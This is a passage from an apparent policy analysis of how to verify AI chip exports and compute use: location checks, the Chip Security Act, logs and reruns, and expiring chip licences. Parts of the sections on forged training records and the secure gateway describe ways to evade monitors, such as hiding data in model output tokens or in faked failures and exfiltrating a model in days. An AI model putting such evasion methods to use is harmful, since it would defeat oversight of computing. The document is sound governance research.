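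The check also does not reveal what a chip is running. A chip can answer a challenge in the middle of a forbidden training run, and its reply would look the same as one from an idle chip.

A disconnected chip cannot respond to a location check. Some data centres, especially military ones, have no internet connection, and chips in boxes have no power. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* acknowledges that delay-based checks reveal little during shipping and storage. This is a serious gap, because Transformer reports that smuggling typically happens in transit, before a chip has responded to its first check. A missing response at this stage would rarely be evidence of theft, since many chips are sold months before they start running.

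A licence could deal with part of this by setting a deadline for the chips' first reply. If the buyer had 90 days from delivery to connect the chips at the approved site, BIS could investigate any that had not replied by then. The buyer would have to report construction delays, which are common, and BIS might then want to see the unopened boxes.

### How often to ask, and what silence means

Challenges take so few resources that a landmark could send them every day. The interval between challenges should be shorter than the time someone needs to move a chip, make worthwhile use of it and bring it back. Moving and installing a large number of servers takes days at least, so even a weekly check would make borrowing chips unattractive. Surprise matters less for these checks than for human inspections, which are months apart.

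A smuggler who keeps the chips in China will probably disconnect them from the landmarks. The inspector then has to decide whether a missed reply is a sign of smuggling, since the chip may have broken down, the operator may have switched it off for maintenance, or a cable may have failed. Counting every missed reply as a violation would put honest operators under constant suspicion, but if missed replies had no consequences, a smuggler could avoid the check by unplugging the chips.

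One solution is to allow a grace period, after which the owner must explain why a chip has not responded. With daily challenges and a week's grace, the authorities would learn that a chip was missing within about eight days. A thousand stolen H100s would need about five months to complete a training run of 10^25 operations, so the authorities would have some time to respond. However, they would still have to find the chips, because a missed challenge does not show where a chip is.

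Inspectors can also use missed replies to choose which chips to check. Suppose 1,000 of an operator's 100,000 chips don't reply, and the operator says they are all broken or under repair, but 100 are actually in China. An inspector sampling the whole fleet would need to check about 2,950 chips for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Sampling only the silent chips would take about 30 checks. This assumes that the other 99,000 replies are genuine and that the inspector can identify a broken chip. A broken chip cannot sign anything to prove its identity, so a smuggler could put a false serial number on a different dead chip.

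IAPS similarly recommends starting with delay-based checks, then sending inspectors or asking for a video tour if something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate convincing footage. If a cable failure takes 20,000 chips offline at once, it makes no sense to visit them all, but a smuggler could use the confusion to remove a few hundred. The inspector should therefore check that the same chips come back online when the connection is restored.

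### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a product that does some of this. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it in December 2025 as optional software that customers would install themselves. The software collects data about the chips' condition and performance, and estimates where the chips are from communication delays between them and servers that Nvidia runs.

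*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports from the company's announcements that Nvidia's service, Fleet Intelligence, is free, that its code is open to inspection, and that it shows customers where their chips are and whether they are working properly. It also uses cryptography to check that nobody has tampered with the chips. Nvidia says the service monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Even if all were B300s, they would be equivalent to about 340,000 H100s, less than 2 per cent of what the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

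On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the service. Neoclouds are companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Customers could use the service to show BIS auditors the identity and location of their chips. Voltgrid News observes that the announcement gave no starting date, no list of chips and no penalty for operators that refuse. It was also unclear whether BIS would receive any of the data outside an audit.

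The requirement covers only some of the places from which chips disappear. It misses front companies that buy servers and never open a data centre, because they are not neoclouds, although they may pretend to be. Voltgrid News, again relaying Tech Times, reports that Nvidia supports attestation in this service only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, which leaves out the many H100s and H200s. The earlier demonstration on H100s suggests that Nvidia could extend the checks to these older chips, and TRT World reported that the company was exploring this.

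Nvidia also depends on its customers to keep the agent running. Threatening to withhold future chips would not deter a front company that planned to disappear after one purchase. Nvidia earns money from the customers it would be checking, so an outside auditor or BIS itself would be a more credible judge of missed replies.

Nvidia says it will also continue to verify shipments at customers' sites, but it is unclear how thorough these visits have been. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia made a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party*, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, claims that Nvidia's general counsel, when interviewed, was unaware of any such checks on H200s the company had sent to China under licence. Checks may still have taken place, but it is odd for the person responsible for those shipments not to know.

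### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some kind of check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By November the Senate had added the act to its version of the annual defence bill, along with two other chip measures, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports.

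It was still not law on 4 December 2026. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that the last senator whose consent was needed had agreed the day before to include the three measures in the final defence package. People familiar with the talks told her that the measures had changed very little. Congress had not yet released or passed the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

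*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the Act's March text at length. The central provision obliges the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced chip going abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern. The requirement also covers chips that move between or within foreign countries, but it does not appear to cover a chip that is already abroad and stays with the same user.

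The act allows the mechanism to be software, hardware or a physical measure, and its definition includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Infobae also lists companies' sworn declarations as an option. The Commerce Department decides which mechanisms are acceptable. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a paper co-written by a company that sells location services, predicts that electronic verification will become the main method.

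Rehman, who has no legal training, rightly objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that operators can prepare for a visit if they know its date. The Center for AI Safety is also right that audits are a necessary option for data centres without an internet connection, but the act does not limit audits to those data centres. If the Commerce Department accepted an annual count on a fixed date from everyone, the act would add little to the visits that officials and sellers already make.

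The March text also gives the government more time than the original bill did. The last column of the table assumes that the president signs the act at the end of December 2026 with these deadlines unchanged.

| Duty | May 2025 text | March 2026 text | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a basic mechanism on exported chips | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Issue a rule on reporting failed checks | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
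| Assess stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | December 2028 |
| Require stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if judged appropriate | Optional, within two years of the assessment | December 2030 |

Giving the two kinds of mechanism different deadlines makes sense. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, argues that companies could introduce delay-based checks quickly because they use functions already on the chips, while other mechanisms may need years of research. But a year seems too long for the delay-based checks. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that they could take as little as six months, which is close to the original deadline. The Commerce Department could also act before the deadlines.

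The reporting duty may prove more important than the choice of mechanism. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the 2025 bill required companies to notify BIS if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with it. A seller that never checked would seldom have such information. The March text also calls for a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. A chip that stopped responding would therefore have to be reported to BIS after that time, even if nobody had evidence of a crime.

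Much then depends on what counts as a reasonable time, which the Commerce Department would have to decide. A week would be difficult for an operator in the middle of repairs, but six months would be long enough for the 1,000 stolen H100s to complete their training run.

The March text allows the department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, but does not require it to. Rehman would make the record compulsory, partly because it could help to verify a future treaty. It would also help with ordinary enforcement, because without a complete list BIS can't tell when a chip has never responded to a location check.

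Representative Bill Huizenga proposed another version as an amendment in June 2026 (House Rules Committee, 2026). It directed the department to assess possible mechanisms and their costs, then recommend a set. It covered illegally "accessed" chips as well as diverted ones. That wording could include remote customers, whom a location check would miss.

### Whether the method is ready

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Former congressional staff told Semafor that Nvidia had said privately in 2025 that locating chips would require entirely new technology and would be easy to fool, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026).

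Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, remembers a different answer. He told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that, by Foster's account, they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not comment. Foster wants the act to pass, so his recollection alone would be weak evidence.

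Nvidia's later conduct is much stronger evidence, and location checks can no longer plausibly be called infeasible. The company makes foreign customers use a location service, so it can hardly maintain that such a service is impossible. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* also describes the underlying methods as relatively mature.

It is still partly fair to call the system untested. The demonstrations show that it works when the operator cooperates, but not how well it would resist well-funded people who have the chips and a strong reason to cheat. A useful next step would be to pay independent experts to try to make a chip in one country pass for a chip in another, and to publish how much it cost them. Even a system they could defeat might be worth having if the attack cost more per chip than smugglers can earn.

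### Whether it would make chips less secure

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy fears that attackers could exploit the mechanism to find or even disable chips in American military or government systems. The Center cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the authorities to read messages. A researcher found a serious flaw in the device the following year, and hardly anyone adopted it.

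The comparison is only partly fair. The Clipper chip gave the authorities access to the content of messages, while a landmark only receives a signature and measures a delay. An expert quoted by AI Frontiers says the check reveals roughly where the chip is and nothing about what the customer is doing. The Center for AI Safety also quotes a clause saying that the act may not be read as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch.

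Software that collects more than a signature is a greater risk. In October 2026 Lava disclosed a serious flaw, which Nvidia has fixed, in a different Nvidia monitoring tool. The flaw let a stranger crash the monitoring without a password. The Vanguard USA reports that Lava also found more than 12,000 chips worldwide through monitoring pages that their operators had left open to the public. No one is known to have taken over a chip this way, but the case shows that monitoring tools can leak information and fail. An attacker who could crash a location service could also stop an honest operator's chips from reporting and so trigger an inspection of that operator.

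These dangers are a reason to keep the mechanism small. A program that only signs challenges can leak far less information than one that also reports temperatures, workloads and faults. Fleet Intelligence combines these functions because its customers want both, but a legal requirement could separate them.

### Whether customers would go elsewhere

Industry groups also warned Congress in July 2025 that the tracking requirements were burdensome and might be too costly. Foreign buyers who distrust American chips may turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Beijing has encouraged this distrust, and its cyber regulator questioned Nvidia about alleged tracking in the summer of 2025 (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*).

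Some buyers may prefer a chip with a location check to no chip at all. AI Frontiers argues that verification could make the US government more willing to allow sales to countries on good terms with both the United States and China. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a regional base in Malaysia, complained to Martin that the new export rules burdened honest customers, but said his company would readily adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. One seller's opinion is weak evidence about the whole market, but it suggests that the risk of lost sales depends on what buyers get in return for accepting the checks.

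Transformer describes Huawei's chips as far behind American ones in quality and scale, so most buyers have little choice for now. The risk to trust is longer-term, and probably comes less from delay measurements than from what may follow them. The act does not require a kill switch, but the Senate's 2025 text directed officials to study ways of changing how illegally acquired chips function. Foster has also said that in 2027 he will propose a stricter law requiring advanced chips to verify a licence before they can connect.

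## Reconstructing what a cluster did between inspections

A chip can pass every location check while it trains a forbidden model. To find out what a cluster did between two visits, an inspector has to rely on records, as a tax auditor does. In most proposals, the operator records the cluster's work as it runs, and the inspector later tests a small random sample of the record.

### From a log entry to a rerun

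The operator logs every job its chips run, including the program, model, data, time and result. It keeps the log secret but immediately gives the inspector a hash of each entry, a short fingerprint computed from the entry with a standard formula. Changing one letter of the entry gives a completely different hash, so the operator cannot rewrite the entry later without the inspector noticing.

The inspector then picks entries at random. The operator must produce each one in full, and the inspector checks that it matches the hash already on file. A separate cluster that both sides trust reruns the job and compares the result with the logged one. An entry should fail this test if the operator never ran the job, and any job the operator did run left its chips less time for anything forbidden.

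The operator has to hand over the hashes before it learns which records the inspector will check, or it could falsify all the others. A fairly small random sample is then enough. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

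A forbidden training run might be a single false entry among millions of true ones. The inspector would do better to pick random chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) rather than random entries, and ask for the entry that covers each. A large job is then more likely to be picked than a small one.

A hash proves only that a log entry has not changed. The entry may have been false from the start, or the operator may have left a job out of the log. Inspectors therefore need evidence that the operator can't easily fake, and researchers have proposed taking it from the chips' memory, the network cables or the power supply.

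### Snapshots of a model in training

Large models don't fit in one chip's memory, so operators spread the weights over many chips, and each chip's share changes at every step of training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using these shares as evidence. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would briefly stop the work, copy the weights in memory and compute their hash. The operator would store the copy, and the chip would keep the hash in a place where only the built-in software can write. The moments would be random because an operator that knew them in advance could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

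Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips at the data centre or at a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. The operator would have to explain each hash with a training transcript, which contains the settings, the data in the order it was used and copies of the whole model from various stages. The transcript shows how much computing the run used and what data the model was trained on.

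Inspectors need to find only one of the chips that took part in a run. Shavit assumes each chip saves one snapshot every ten days on average, so a chip that works on a run for 30 days has a 95 per cent chance of holding at least one snapshot from it. For an operator with 100,000 H100s, about 770 chip inspections a year give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, would take about 24,000 inspections a year. These figures apply to runs that reach twice the limit, because a snapshot from before the model crossed the limit does not show a violation.

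Shavit also estimates how many inspectors the whole world would need. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, about 232,000 chips would have to be examined each year. If each inspector examined 1,000 a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate may already be too low, because it assumes a stock with the computing power of 30 million H100s, and total sales have probably passed that during 2026.

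Shavit built no prototype and describes the paper as a high-level design with a list of open problems. The operator would lose time whenever a chip paused and would have to store model copies that may be terabytes each, but nobody has measured the total overhead. The built-in software would also have to find the weights, which different programs keep in different parts of memory. Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its chips, so chipmakers are at least familiar with controlling what such software does. But many chips already in use lack the necessary security features.

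### Proof-of-learning and forged histories

Shavit took the method for checking transcripts from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia and colleagues, 2021), which addresses the different problem of how a developer can prove that it trained a model itself. The developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals during training. The checker picks a few pairs of neighbouring copies and, for each pair, repeats the training steps from the earlier copy using the recorded data. The result should be very close to the later copy. If the copies divide a run into 1,000 segments and the checker repeats 20 of them, the check uses about 2 per cent of the original computing.

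Other researchers have since shown how to forge records that pass the original test. The security standard in *Proof-of-Learning* is also too low for an arms-control agreement, because a forgery counts as dishonest only if it takes less computing than an honest proof. That makes sense against a thief who wants to avoid the computing needed for training, but a government hiding a forbidden model might willingly use twice as much. It would also know the model's true history and could alter it slightly, while a thief would have to invent one.

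An operator could commit a simple forgery by falsely claiming that a snapshot of trained weights shows the random weights a model starts with. It could also present one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last one stopped and each below the limit. Shavit would therefore require operators to generate the starting weights from a short number with a known formula, so that inspectors can reproduce them.

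Operators could also hash their data and settings before training begins, when they don't yet know which weights the chips will save and so can't prepare a false history that leads to them. This works poorly for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the results of its own attempts, because much of the data is generated during training.

Inspectors can make forgery riskier by keeping some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. But Shavit knew of no method that was both efficient and provably hard to fool, and in 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed tests for forged data and code as an unsolved problem. Until someone solves that problem, a transcript that passes the inspectors' tests is useful evidence of what an operator trained, but not proof.

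### Secret data and reruns that do not match

Shavit proposes that the operator keep transcripts secret by bringing the data to a trusted cluster with no outside connection. Software there would compare the data with the hashes, repeat part of the work and report only whether the check succeeded.

Baker and colleagues describe how two hostile governments might share such a cluster. The inspector would supply and run the machines so that it could trust the results. The operator would control the room, limit what information left it and stop staff from taking storage devices out. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". In a pilot, the UK's AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic used security features of existing chips to run confidential safety tests. The pilot is encouraging, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current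 versions of those features.

Even when everyone is honest, a rerun may give a slightly different result. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In a long training run, the differences grow. Rerunning only short segments limits this growth, but the inspector still has to accept some deviation.

If the tolerance is too tight, honest operators will fail. If one honest rerun in a thousand doesn't match, 3,200 checks would produce about three failures at a site with no violations. The inspector would expect the same number at a site where one record in a thousand was false and every rerun worked perfectly. Honest mismatches therefore have to be much rarer than the violations the inspector is looking for. A looser tolerance reduces false alarms but gives the operator more room to cheat.

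The best remedy is to make the work exactly repeatable. Cankaya and colleagues report that many common inference programs already give identical results when the hardware, software and group of questions are the same. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that makes one of its leading models repeatable in this way, apparently with little loss of speed. An operator would have to log which questions it processed together and which version of each program it used. This largely answers the objection for inference, but training is harder because each step depends on all the earlier ones.

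### Recording what crosses the edge of a cluster

Cankaya and colleagues propose checking the traffic in and out of a cluster with a Secure Gateway Device that covers every cable between the chips and the outside world. The device would hash all the questions, answers and files that pass through and send only the hashes to the inspector, while the operator stored the contents. The inspector could later ask for any of this traffic and have a trusted cluster check that the declared model produced the answers in it. The operator could still do hidden work inside the cluster, but would find it hard to get the results out.

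An operator might try to hide messages in ordinary traffic, for example in the timing of data packets or in the numbers that identify a connection. The device would therefore send packets on a fixed schedule and replace the identifying numbers with random ones. To stop either side from choosing the random numbers, each would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two. A glass splitter would copy the light in the inspector's cable so the operator could see everything the inspector received.

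The inspector might also try to guess the model's text from the hashes. Models produce text in fragments called tokens, each a word or part of one, and there are only about 200,000 of them. If every token had its own hash, the inspector could compute all 200,000 hashes and match them to the recorded ones to read the text. Hashing at least ten tokens together would make this impractical.

Storing a cluster's outgoing traffic would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of outgoing traffic from 100,000 chips would fill at most 1,260 petabytes of hard drives, which would cost about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices. This is less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre, although it excludes backups and the machines that hold the drives. Better packaging of the data could cut the volume by several orders of magnitude.

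No one has built the device. A simulation of it handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. Equipment that cleans traffic at the higher speed already exists, and the German stock exchange uses similar taps to monitor trading, so the parts are not speculative. A small demonstration should take a few engineers several months.

The largest remaining leak is in the answers. If the inspector tolerates small differences in reruns, the operator can hide about a tenth of a bit in each token. A cluster of 200,000 busy chips could then secretly send out 40 megabits a second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact reruns would close this leak. The operator could also send data by faking hardware failures at chosen moments, but only about 1,000 bits a day, or roughly 125 letters of text.

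The device also needs guards and shielding around the building, since an operator could otherwise send data by radio or through power lines. It suits inference much better than training, because most training traffic stays inside the cluster. Baker and colleagues note that tapping all communication between chips would require redesigning the hardware next to them.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

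A log can be incomplete even if every entry in it is true. Compute accounting is a way to look for omissions by comparing the work a cluster could have done with the work its records account for. Scher and Thiergart describe the aim as showing that there aren't enough chip-hours left over for a violation.

A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available over 30 days. If receipts (log entries that the inspector accepts) account for 6.9 million, then 300,000 are unaccounted for. At an assumed 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, those hours amount to about 4 × 10^23 operations. That is more than training GPT-3 took, but only about 4 per cent of the European Union's threshold of 10^25. The assumed speed is 40 per cent of an H100's maximum on 16-bit numbers, and an operator that trained with 8-bit numbers could do about twice as much.

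The missing hours may have an innocent explanation, since chips break down or wait for work. A power meter can help check this, because an idle chip uses much less electricity than a busy one. If the operator instead filled the gap with false entries, an inspector who picked 71 chip-hours at random would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false entry.

The acceptable share of unexplained work depends on the size of the cluster. If the same share were unexplained every month, this operator would need almost two years to accumulate 10^25 unexplained operations, whereas one with 100,000 chips would need about ten weeks. An agreement should therefore limit the running total of unexplained operations rather than their monthly percentage.

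The operator could also exaggerate how long its permitted jobs took. If the jobs needed 10 per cent fewer hours than recorded on the receipts, another 690,000 chip-hours would be available. Together with the missing chip-hours, that would be enough for 1.4 × 10^24 operations.

Baker and colleagues suggest looking for three signs that a cluster ran undeclared work alongside its declared jobs. The declared jobs seem unnecessarily slow, the chips use more power than those jobs need, and detailed measurements such as heat or electromagnetic signals do not fit the declared work. To recognise these signs, inspectors need to know how fast a competent operator could do each job and how much power it would take. Working that out is still a research problem, and an honest but inefficient operator would look much like one hiding work.

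Accurate accounts might also require making and installing millions of sensors, one for every chip. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise. An operator could hide a small violation within the margin of error, so the method is better at ruling out large training runs than small ones.

### Telling training from inference

An agreement might allow inference but restrict training. Classifiers have recognised training when the operator cooperated, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings would be reliable against a government trying to disguise its work. They think temporary access to the code could make classification feasible, because inspectors could then record what known jobs look like on that cluster.

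Baker and colleagues treat such classification only as a supplement. Even a perfect classifier would not distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one, or show what a model in use was doing. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to separate training from other work, such as climate modelling, and would exempt some chips from taking snapshots. The inspector could then vouch only for the chips the operator agreed to have monitored.

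Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting bandwidth, the rate at which data can pass between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a slow one to the rest of the cluster. Sending answers to customers requires little bandwidth, while chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data.

As a rough estimate, 128 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, at 200 bytes per token, send out about 51 megabytes a second. Over the same connection, exchanging one byte for each weight of a trillion-weight model would take more than five hours. If a training run needed 1,000 such exchanges, they would take over seven months.

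Scher and Thiergart think operators could probably set up such limits with minor changes to existing technology, if inspectors could visit and monitor the site. The inspectors would not need to see any code. But developers are finding ways to train with fewer exchanges, which weakens these limits. The 128 chips could also train a smaller model on their own. At the speed assumed above, they could do about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in a year, several times what GPT-3 needed.

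### Six layers of evidence

Since each method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification. Three depend on technology and three on people.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records that the chips make and sign | Many chips may be too easy to hack and need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
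| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical signals, together with reruns | Imprecise, and dependent on a trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who report violations | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Employees who contradict each other or reveal something | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

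A complete verification layer has to confirm that declarations are accurate, check that the declared work follows the rules, and find undeclared work in both known and hidden clusters. A cheat will exploit whichever of these tasks the inspectors do worst. Even an excellent system for rerunning declared work is therefore little use against a government that can build a secret data centre.

Replacing insecure chips could be extremely expensive. Four million H100s would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use. Taps and sensors avoid much of this expense because operators could add them to existing equipment. Their makers could also design them for security, whereas AI chip designers are under pressure to put speed first.

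The layers that depend on people need the least preparation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a secret project of that size would have many potential whistleblowers. A government could use a much smaller team, though, especially if AI systems take over engineering work. Baker and colleagues reply that people would still have to build and maintain the data centres.

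Layers add the most when they fail for different reasons. Three fully independent layers, each with a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation, would together have an 88 per cent chance. But a government that picked a few loyal engineers and watched them closely would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and foreign spying all at once, so counting these as three separate safeguards would be unwise.

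None of the technical records covers a hidden cluster. Shavit therefore also proposes tracking new AI chips from the factory onwards and keeping a directory of their owners. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips advanced enough to qualify, so monitoring production seems manageable. Finding the chips sold before the directory existed would be much harder, and inspectors could rule out only violations that needed more computing power than the chips they never found could provide in total.

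### How soon such a system could work

Published estimates of development time range from a few months to an unspecified number of years, partly because they refer to different things. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that most of the methods they reviewed would need years of research and development. One exception was a secure processor that operators could add to existing chips, for instance to compare a chip's memory with the job it was supposed to be running. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years.

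Harack and colleagues were more optimistic in July 2025, concluding that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even without speculative advances in technology. One scheme they describe would need special verification hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had verified. Baker and colleagues, writing the same month, gave no date, but they expected governments to be able to get round the technical layers until researchers had made substantial progress. Cankaya and colleagues allow a few months, but only for a small demonstration of their device.

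These estimates are compatible because, after a working demonstration, it would still take years to try to break the system, manufacture and install it, and negotiate who could enter which building. Checks on inference will probably be ready before checks on training, because much inference can already be rerun exactly and there is no long history to forge.

Operators could start keeping records before the tests are ready. Shavit suggests that companies publish hashes of their training transcripts now, and inspectors could later apply better tests to the same records. A company that did this would learn how much the record-keeping costs, though it would not prove that it had no other models.

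## Chips that stop unless permission is renewed

Logs and reruns can show that an operator broke the rules, but they don't stop the chips. A chip that needs new permission after a limited time would stop by itself if that permission weren't renewed. The permission, also called a licence, is a small file, separate from the export licence that BIS grants for a sale.

### From one licence to the next

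*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version. The issuer, which would normally be a regulator, writes a licence file that identifies one chip, gives the licence a number and states how many clock cycles (a processor's basic time steps) the chip may run. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, a little under a week of work at an assumed 1.7 billion cycles a second. The issuer then signs the file with a secret key.

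The chip's built-in software contains the matching public key. When the chip starts up, it checks the signature, confirms that the file names this chip, and compares the licence number with the highest one it has already used. If the licence is valid, the chip permanently records the licence number, so the owner can't reuse the file, and adds the allowed cycles to a counter. The counter runs down as the chip works, and when it reaches zero, the chip stops computing until it has another licence.

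Researchers call this offline licensing because the chip does not need a connection to the issuer. The owner of an isolated data centre could use another computer to email the issuer a list of the centre's chips, then carry the licences in on a drive.

An owner might also save up licences in case the issuer stops renewing them. Petrie therefore suggests that the issuer ask for an attestation that a chip has used its old licences before it grants more. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a later design in which the chip produces a new random number for each request. The licence works only with that number, so old licences are useless.

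### Why a remote off-switch is less reliable

With a remote off-switch, the chip runs until it receives a command to stop. The command can take effect within seconds, whereas a chip that needs a licence may run for weeks before the licence expires. But the command needs a working connection, and whoever holds the chip can unplug the cable or put the chip in a shielded room. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that letting a licence expire is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely. If the holder cuts the connection, the chip can't receive its next licence and stops when the current one expires.

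The issuer still has to know when to refuse a renewal. Someone who steals chips from an honest operator would have to submit a false application, but an operator that misuses its own chips can keep applying as usual. The issuer therefore needs evidence before each renewal, such as a location check or receipts for recent work. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes requiring new chips to attest their location in order to function.

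### How much work a licence leaves

Once the issuer grants a licence, it cannot stop the chips from computing until the licence expires, so a longer licence allows more computing. If N chips each do r operations a second and the licence lasts L seconds, they can do N × r × L operations before they stop.

Suppose somebody seizes a running cluster of 10,000 chips on the day the issuer renews its licences. At an assumed 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, the cluster can do about 10^25 operations in the 30 days before a monthly licence expires, or about 2.4 × 10^24 in the seven days before a weekly one does. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than about 10^25 operations to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The stolen cluster could finish training a model of about that size under a monthly licence, but could complete only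 about a quarter of the training under a weekly one.

| Chips in the stolen cluster | 1-day licence | 7-day licence | 30-day licence | 90-day licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% of the EU threshold | 2% | 10% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 24% | 104% | 311% |
| 100,000 | 35% | 242% | 1,037% | 3,110% |

The issuer should therefore base the licence length on the largest cluster it could lose. Thieves are unlikely to take 100,000 chips, but a host government could seize a data centre of that size. Licences would have to last less than three days to expire before such a cluster reached the European threshold.

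Thieves have to switch chips off to carry them away, and in both of Petrie's designs a chip loses the rest of its current licence when it is switched off. The thieves would need spare licences to start the chips again. The table applies in full to a cluster that somebody takes over while it is running, or whose operator openly stops obeying the rules.

The calculation also leaves out the time the issuer takes to discover misuse. If an operator misuses its chips for 90 days before anyone notices, a weekly licence stops the chips within 97 days of the first misuse. An unfinished training run isn't necessarily wasted, because the thief can save the partly trained weights and continue on other chips. Short licences are even less effective against someone who already has a dangerous model, because they can use it heavily before the licence expires. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens a second,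 10,000 chips could write about 1.7 trillion tokens in one day.

### A second processor that enforces rules

A simple licence lets a chip do anything until the licence expires. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which would also limit what the chip can do. A guarantee processor between the AI chip and the outside world could inspect and block data and instructions passing between them. A tamper-proof enclosure would surround both processors. If somebody broke into it, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip.

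Suppose the rules limit any training run to 10^25 operations. Each guarantee processor counts the operations that its chip contributes to the model and sends a signed total to the next chip along with the results. The processors add up these totals without counting anything twice, and block further training when the sum reaches the limit. Other rules could require safety tests at set points during training, or allow the weights to leave only in encrypted form, for use on approved devices.

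The processor may also have to install a signed update at regular intervals, such as every three months, or it will block the chip, which makes the update another form of renewable licence. A seized cluster of 10,000 chips could do about 3 × 10^25 operations in three months, although the rules already installed would still apply. The authorities could shorten the interval in a crisis, but a seized cluster would keep its old interval if nobody installed the change.

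The extra processor might not slow the chips down much. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to neighbouring chips would take computing power equal to about 3 per cent of the H100's own. They suggest building the guarantee processor into the part that connects a server to the network, which manufacturers could replace without redesigning the AI chip.

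Even a perfect device could not determine how people will use the results. A search for weaknesses in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. A developer could also combine several smaller models, each below the limit, into a more capable system. Petrie and colleagues propose setting the limits cautiously to allow for this. The original idea was for the chips to enforce all the rules themselves, without any authority knowing who owned them. Petrie and colleagues now consider this unlikely to be feasible, partly because early versions would need occasional inspections, and inspectors have to know where the chips are.

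### Several signatures for one training run

With either kind of device, several parties could share the power to give permission. A large training run would start only if the chips received valid signatures from enough of them, much as two people must act together to launch a nuclear weapon.

The number of signatures required determines who can block a run. If one government's signature is enough, each government can approve its own runs and none can block another's. If all must sign, any government can block any run. If a majority must sign, governments that form a majority can approve their own runs and block everyone else's.

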